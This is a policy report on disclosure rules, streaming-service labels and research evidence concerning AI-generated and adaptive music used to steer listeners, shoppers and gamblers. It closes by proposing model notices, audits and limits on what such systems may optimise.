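Suppose a European shop plays AI-generated music that adapts to its sales, as Tonada's does. The generator's maker must mark the tracks as AI-generated, but the shop doesn't have to tell customers that AI made them or that their tempo responds to sales. The shop isn't reading anyone's emotions, and if it uses only sales totals, it isn't processing customers' personal data either. The ban on manipulation doesn't apply because it requires significant harm, which slow music that slightly increases sales doesn't cause.

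If the shop replaces its customer counter with a radar like BREATH's and uses it to infer people's moods, it must put up a notice. It would also have to find a way to exclude its staff, because the radar would read cashiers as well as customers, and inferring workers' emotions on the job is illegal.

A company whose focus app reads a user's heart rate has more duties. Under the GDPR, it must tell her why it collects the data, and it usually needs her explicit consent. If it also secretly used her heart rate to find music that kept her listening longer, it would break the law, because that is a different purpose from helping her concentrate.

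It is less clear whether the app must give the AI Act's notice about emotion recognition. An app that concludes from a listener's fast pulse that she is anxious is inferring an emotion. An app that slows the music whenever her pulse passes 90 beats per minute may not be, although she would hear the same thing. If her employer required her to use the app, the same distinction could determine whether the Act bans it.

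The law leaves people least able to see how they are being steered when the music is in an advert. A car company, for example, might run an online video advert with a soundtrack that AI generates to suit each viewer. On a platform covered by the Digital Services Act, viewers must be able to find out who paid for the advert and the main reasons they are seeing it. The music generator's maker must mark the soundtrack as AI-generated. If the car company uses personal data to choose the soundtrack, it must also disclose that purpose, but viewers might read only the words "personalised advertising" in a privacy notice.

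She would not learn from any of this that her neighbour saw the same car advert with different music. The rules on targeting cover who sees an advert, not changes to its soundtrack. The soundtrack isn't a deep fake unless it imitates something like a real singer's voice, and the manipulation ban would apply only if the advert were likely to do serious harm, for example by pushing people with debts towards a ruinous loan.

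Political adverts have stricter rules. Since October 2025, an EU regulation has required them to carry a label that names the sponsor and discloses whether the advert targets particular people. But a voter who reads the label still wouldn't learn that the campaign had picked frightening music for her and hopeful music for someone else.

### The closest thing to purpose disclosure

A full purpose disclosure would tell people what effect a piece of music is meant to have, on whom, and using which data. The laws above require parts of this. The GDPR covers the data and what a company will do with it, but doesn't apply when a shop plays the same slow playlist to everyone to steer their behaviour. Sponsorship rules require disclosure of who paid, and AI labels show how the music was made.

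The best model for a disclosure rule may be a New York law on prices. Since November 2025, most businesses that set individual prices there using customers' personal data have had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice appears next to the price, so customers see it while they can still decide not to buy. A similar notice for shop music might read "We chose this music to encourage you to stay longer."

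## Do labels and warnings protect listeners?

Today's labels deal with whether AI made the music, and they are often missing. A shop sign explaining why the music is being played would tell people more than any of these labels. Experiments on other kinds of influence suggest that people often respond to an influence even when they know about it, though there is some evidence that moods are an exception.

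### Who labels AI-generated music

Deezer detects AI-generated music by analysing the audio, while Spotify and Apple Music rely mainly on the people who deliver the music to say how they made it.

According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day when Deezer receives 90,000 AI-generated tracks and 90,000 human ones, it would miss about 180 and wrongly flag fewer than 9. These are the company's own figures, and they probably don't cover tracks altered to fool the detector. Deezer tags whole albums to reduce errors further, and only tags music that is fully AI-generated. Wendel reports that Deezer also plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes such music from search results.

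Spotify credits AI use in songs with a standard from DDEX, which sets the format for the data that record companies send to streaming services. Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* argues that AI use is a spectrum, so the industry shouldn't have to sort every song into "is AI" or "not AI". Artists can instead credit AI with a particular role, such as the lyrics, vocals or production. The credits are optional, and artists submit them through their distributor, the company that delivers their music to streaming services. Spotify says listeners can see the credits only on a phone, in the song credits or on the screen for the current track. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* reports that the rollout began with customers of one distributor, DistroKid.

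In autumn 2026 Spotify also began adding an "AI Persona" badge to some artist profiles. Artists can declare themselves AI personas, or Spotify can review a profile and mark it "Likely AI Persona", a decision the artist can appeal. Spotify leaves these artists out of its recommendations unless a listener shows interest, for example by following one. But the badge covers only artists who present themselves as realistic human beings, and Spotify says it isn't about how they made the music. A supplier of AI-generated sleep music that uses a picture of a lake as its profile image would apparently not get a badge.

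A third badge, "Verified by Spotify", marks artists the company has judged to be human. CBS News described it as showing whether a person or AI created a song, but the badge appears on the artist's profile, and a real person can still use a generator to make songs. Spotify says it has verified more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. This coverage is less useful for functional music, because people who put on a study playlist mostly haven't searched for the artists on it.

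Apple Music told its suppliers in August 2026 that they must tag anything in which AI created "a material portion" of the recording, composition, artwork or video. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, reports that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. Belfiore (2026), in *À son tour, Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés*, reports that Apple has a tool to check the tags but gave no details of how it would enforce the rule.

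| Service | Who declares AI use | Who checks | Partial AI use | What listeners see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Nobody has to | Deezer's detector | No tag | A tag on the album |
| Spotify, AI credits | The artist, by choice | No routine check announced | A credit for each role | A line in the credits, on phones |
| Spotify, AI Persona | The artist, or Spotify | Spotify's reviewers, for artists with large enough audiences | Not relevant | A badge beside the artist's name |
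| Apple Music | The label or distributor | Apple has a checking tool | A tag if AI made a "material portion" | "Made With AI", promised for late 2026 |

Other services have simpler policies. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose AI use, Qobuz labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations, and Amazon Music has rules against deception and spam but no other explicit AI policy, according to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026). Bandcamp banned AI-generated songs in January 2026. Tidal used to label them and pay no royalties on them, but decided this wasn't enough and set a ban on fully AI-generated tracks for 9 December. It expected to delete 29 million songs and said 96% of AI-generated songs are never played.

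These policies treat mixed music differently. Suppose a pianist writes and plays a calm melody, and a generator adds strings and drums. Deezer wouldn't tag the track, and Tidal would keep it. On Spotify, the pianist could credit AI with the strings and drums or say nothing. On Apple Music, her distributor would have to decide whether they are a material portion of the track.

In July 2026 several music industry bodies proposed two shared labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". To count as "AI-Assisted", a recording must be created substantially by humans, with people performing the lead vocals and primary instruments. The pianist's track would probably qualify, but probably not if she wrote the melody and had a generator play it.

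### When the label is missing

The same fully AI-generated release can be labelled on one service but not on another. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes a Guardian investigation that found this with well-known AI acts such as Sienna Rose. The investigation drew on a leaked report by one of the three major record companies, which compete with AI-generated music and so have a reason to look for labelling failures. But the services didn't dispute the examples. YouTube updated the tracks in question, and Apple asked its suppliers to review theirs.

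The leaked report rated Deezer the most consistent, but Deezer acknowledged that uploaders can get past its detector with tools that remove the traces of AI. On services that depend on declarations, an uploader who wants to deceive listeners only has to leave the form blank.

A missing label can mislead people. According to *Apple's New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse* (Anthony, 2026), Apple announced that it would take a missing tag to mean no AI was used. Listeners may reason the same way. In a 2020 study of news headlines, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false ones without warnings. If half of all AI-generated tracks had labels, listeners might become more confident that the other half were made by humans.

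Shoppers don't see these labels, because they hear the track over a loudspeaker and the tag is in a streaming app. Viewers also don't see labels for most background music in videos, because any notice they get is about the video, not its soundtrack. The law seldom helps, since most of the marks it requires on AI-generated audio are hidden.

In the November 2026 survey that Wendel reports, 80% of respondents said services should label all AI music, including music that AI only helped to make. Among streaming users, 72% wanted to know when their service recommends fully AI-generated music.

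### What an origin label changes

Labels can change which music people say they like. In the MIT Media Lab's comparison of Suno with a human composer, people's preferences depended partly on whether the labels were true, false or missing.

| Labels | Preferred Suno's calm piece | Preferred Suno's upbeat piece | Judged the human pieces more effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 41% | 37% | 61% |
| None | 69% | 39% | 63% |
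| False | 72% | 50% | 53% |

The labels had a statistically significant effect on preference (p = 0.002), but not on which piece people thought conveyed the mood better (p = 0.259). The clearest difference was between true and false labels. The difference between a true label and no label, which is the choice a service has to make, was not significant after Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri adjusted for multiple comparisons.

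The study also can't show that labels leave judgements of effectiveness unchanged. Each group had about 50 people, who each judged two pairs, so the margin of error on a difference between groups is roughly 14 percentage points. All participants had read a warning that some labels might be wrong, which may have weakened the labels' effect.

Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people rate music lower when they think AI made it. Stammer and colleagues list three that found no consistent bias, using string quartets, pop, and a mixture of classical and pop. In another experiment, people rated pieces before and after learning who had composed them, and gave the AI-generated ones lower ratings afterwards. Listeners in a study by Ansani and colleagues liked identical piano performances better when they believed a human was playing.

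The style of music may explain some of the disagreement. In experiments by Shank and colleagues, people liked classical music less if they thought AI had composed it, but the label made no difference with electronic music, perhaps because people already expect it to sound artificial. Many focus and relaxation tracks are electronic, so an AI label may not make listeners like them less.

People's existing attitudes to AI may also matter. In the piano study, they affected how strongly listeners reacted to the supposed performer, and in Stammer and colleagues' own experiment they were the best predictor of liking. The MIT study found no such link. Even people who strongly opposed AI in music preferred Suno's pieces two-thirds of the time, though many listeners mistook Suno's music for human work.

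In all these studies, people rated music they were paying attention to. None of them shows whether an AI label would make a shopper leave sooner or a gambler stop playing.

### Telling people about a nudge

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing any options. Many nudges are defaults, where one option is already selected. Researchers have found that defaults usually still work after people learn about them.

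Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life. On some forms the preselected options favoured comfort, and on others they favoured living as long as possible. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The defaults still influenced choices in both cases.

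Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, tested two kinds of warning about a default. People in a laboratory could give some of their money to reduce carbon emissions, and the default was a large amount. Some were told that the default might influence them, some were told its purpose, and some were told both. None of these notices significantly changed the default's effect.

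Kroese and colleagues (2016) found something similar when they put healthy snacks beside the tills in shops at Dutch railway stations. People bought more of them, and adding a sign that explained the purpose didn't noticeably reduce the effect. But most people approve of healthy eating, so shoppers had little reason to resist. They might react differently to a sign saying that the shop had put its most profitable chocolate there.

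Defaults also have a much stronger effect on behaviour than most functional music. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 tests of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. A default may still work after it is disclosed because accepting it saves effort, or because people take it as a recommendation, and a warning changes neither of these reasons. People can also see a preselected option and undo it, whereas shoppers can't change the tempo of the music in a store.

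### Moods may be different

People may correct for a mood once they know where it came from. In *Mood, Awareness, and Product Evaluation* (1993), Gorn and colleagues used music to put people in a good or bad mood and asked them to rate a pair of stereo speakers. People in a good mood gave higher ratings, but not when the researchers had first pointed out that the music had caused their mood.

The usual explanation is that people consult their feelings when they judge something. Someone who feels good while looking at a pair of speakers concludes that she likes them, unless she realises that the feeling came from a song. In a 1983 experiment, Schwarz and Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People were less satisfied with their lives when it rained, but the difference largely disappeared if the caller began by asking about the weather.

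That evidence has weaknesses. Both experiments were small, and Lucas and Lawless (2013) found almost no link between the weather and life satisfaction in surveys of about a million Americans. A caller who asks about the weather also draws attention to it just before the question, whereas a shopper may read a sign at the entrance and choose wine 20 minutes later.

Even if the explanation is right, it wouldn't cover everything music does. A customer who knows that French music brings France to mind can ask herself whether she really wants a Bordeaux. But if slow music makes her walk more slowly, she has no judgement to correct. She would have to notice her pace and keep adjusting it. Nobody seems to have tried the obvious test of putting up a sign about the music in some shops but not others and comparing sales.

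### Sponsorship notices and AI-written arguments

Sponsorship notices have been more reliable at making people sceptical. Eisend and colleagues (2020) pooled experiments on disclosing that a company had paid for an article, video or post. The notices helped people recognise the content as advertising and made them somewhat less favourable towards the brand. A sponsorship notice, unlike a sign about healthy snacks, shows people that someone who seemed independent has an interest in persuading them.

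A label can only protect people who notice it. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed people a labelled advert that looked like an online news story, and fewer than one in ten recognised it as an advert. Labels in the middle or at the bottom of the page worked better than those at the top, which readers skipped over.

Labels on AI-written arguments seem to do less. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. This effect did not differ significantly by whether people thought the author was an AI model, a human expert or neither, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The AI label described the model as an expert, which may have reassured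 people.

Readers can also judge an argument by its content, whoever wrote it. A label showing the argument's origin gives them no reason to think it is wrong, just as a label on a calming track gives listeners no reason to stop feeling calm.

### Why disclose an influence that still works?

People can agree to be influenced. Someone who downloads a sleep app wants the music to help her sleep, and she would be disappointed if reading about it stopped it from working. A notice is useful to her because it lets her check that the app is designed to do what she wants. An app designed to help people sleep and one designed to keep them listening may play similar music, but she might accept only the first.

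A notice also lets people avoid the influence without resisting it. A gambler who can't ignore the sounds while playing may be able to mute them before starting. But few people may do this, and the most susceptible may be the least likely to. In the earlier example, adaptive sounds cost 20,000 susceptible players a total of €10 million extra a year. If 5% of those players switched the sounds off, and their losses were typical of the group, they would save €500,000 a year and the others would still lose €9.5 million.

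The strongest reason for disclosure may be that it helps people other than the listener. A company that has to state its objective can be caught lying about it. If an app claims to optimise for calm but its software is set to maximise minutes listened, a regulator can treat the notice as a false statement, which is much easier to prove than manipulation. Journalists and rival companies can compare notices, and staff can object to an objective they would be embarrassed to disclose publicly.

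Disclosure might also change whether the influence counts as manipulation, but only on definitions that require it to be hidden.

### A model notice for adaptive music

A useful notice would answer the four questions in the table, which gives possible wording for two imaginary products.

| Question | Listening app | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| What is the objective? | "This music adapts to keep you listening for longer." | "This music adapts to increase our sales." |
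| Who benefits? | "We earn more when you listen for longer." | "The shop and its music supplier." |
| What data does it use? | "Your skips, the time of day and your heart rate." | "Sales totals and the number of people in the shop. Nothing about you personally." |
| How can you switch it off? | "Tap here for music that doesn't adapt." | "We play no music from 9 to 11 a.m." |

The first answer must state what the software maximises. Otherwise nearly every company will write that it chooses music "to improve your experience". If a system has several objectives, the company should list any that carry substantial weight, and it should have to update the notice when it changes an objective.

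An app could show a notice before the first track and keep that notice one tap away. A shop would need a sign at the entrance, where people can still decide not to go in. An off switch is harder to design for a shop, because one customer can't turn off the music for everyone. Quiet hours, which some supermarkets already hold for autistic customers, are one compromise, but they don't help cashiers, who would need a say in the music itself.

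For political and commercial videos, the notice should also say that other people are getting a different soundtrack. "Other viewers may hear different music" would be enough.

### Alternatives to telling people

An audit can find harm that listeners wouldn't notice. A streaming service could give a random 1% of its users music that doesn't adapt, and share the records for both groups with an auditor. The comparison group should hear ordinary music rather than silence, so that the audit measures the effect of the adaptation. The auditor would compare spending, listening time and reported mood, and look separately at the people most at risk, since a serious effect on a few of them might not show up in the average.

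A single shop has too few customers for such an audit, but its supplier might be able to run one by playing fixed music in some of the many shops it serves.

Regulators could also limit what a system may optimise. For example, they could ban gambling sites from tuning their music to raise betting, which would protect players who never read notices. The ban would be easy to write and fairly easy to check in the software's settings. But a company could switch to a permitted objective that rises and falls with betting, such as the length of each visit, so regulators would still need audits to see whether betting went up.

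Limits on sensors would prevent less steering than they seem to, because a shop could still use its sales data to steer customers. The main reasons for such limits are to protect privacy and to stop companies from finding out when a particular person is anxious or tired.

A non-adaptive default would protect people who ignore notices, because music would stay fixed unless the listener turned adaptation on. This suits headphones and apps. Users of a focus app who want the music to follow their heartbeat can opt in once, and a company that optimises for minutes listened would have to explain why anyone should agree. The default wouldn't work in shops, where customers can't make separate choices, and it would be hard to justify there when the likely harm is a small extra purchase.

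The best choice probably depends on what people stand to lose. A small café with a slow playlist hardly needs regulating. A sign seems enough for a shop with adaptive music. The case for audits and for limits on what the system may optimise for is strongest for gambling apps, because people can lose so much.

### Cost, fatigue and evasion

A sign costs little, but complying with a labelling rule may be expensive. A shopkeeper who buys music from a supplier may not know what the software maximises, so the supplier would have to be required to write the notice. Audits cost more than signs, and a rule that applied equally to everyone would favour Spotify over a start-up. Exempting small companies would reduce that disadvantage, but a small gambling site can still seriously harm its players.

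Too many notices would make people ignore them all. Nearly every shop chooses its music to please customers or sell more, so shoppers would learn almost nothing from a sign in every window. Website users already dismiss cookie notices without reading them. In an experiment by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 people signed up for an invented social network, and 98% missed a clause agreeing to give up their first-born child. Restricting notices to music that adapts or uses personal data would keep them rare enough to be worth reading.

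Disclosure can also make companies behave worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers inflated their advice more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt the people they advised had been warned. Those people didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Shop owners who put up a sign about their music might similarly feel free to use it more aggressively to influence customers.

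Companies could also avoid a rule about adaptive music by doing the learning somewhere else. A supplier could let its software experiment on shoppers in one country for a year, work out which tracks made them spend most, and sell those tracks as a fixed playlist. The music in the shop would not adapt, so the shop would not need a sign. To close that gap, the rule would have to cover any music chosen by testing its effect on listeners' behaviour, even if it was sold on a CD.
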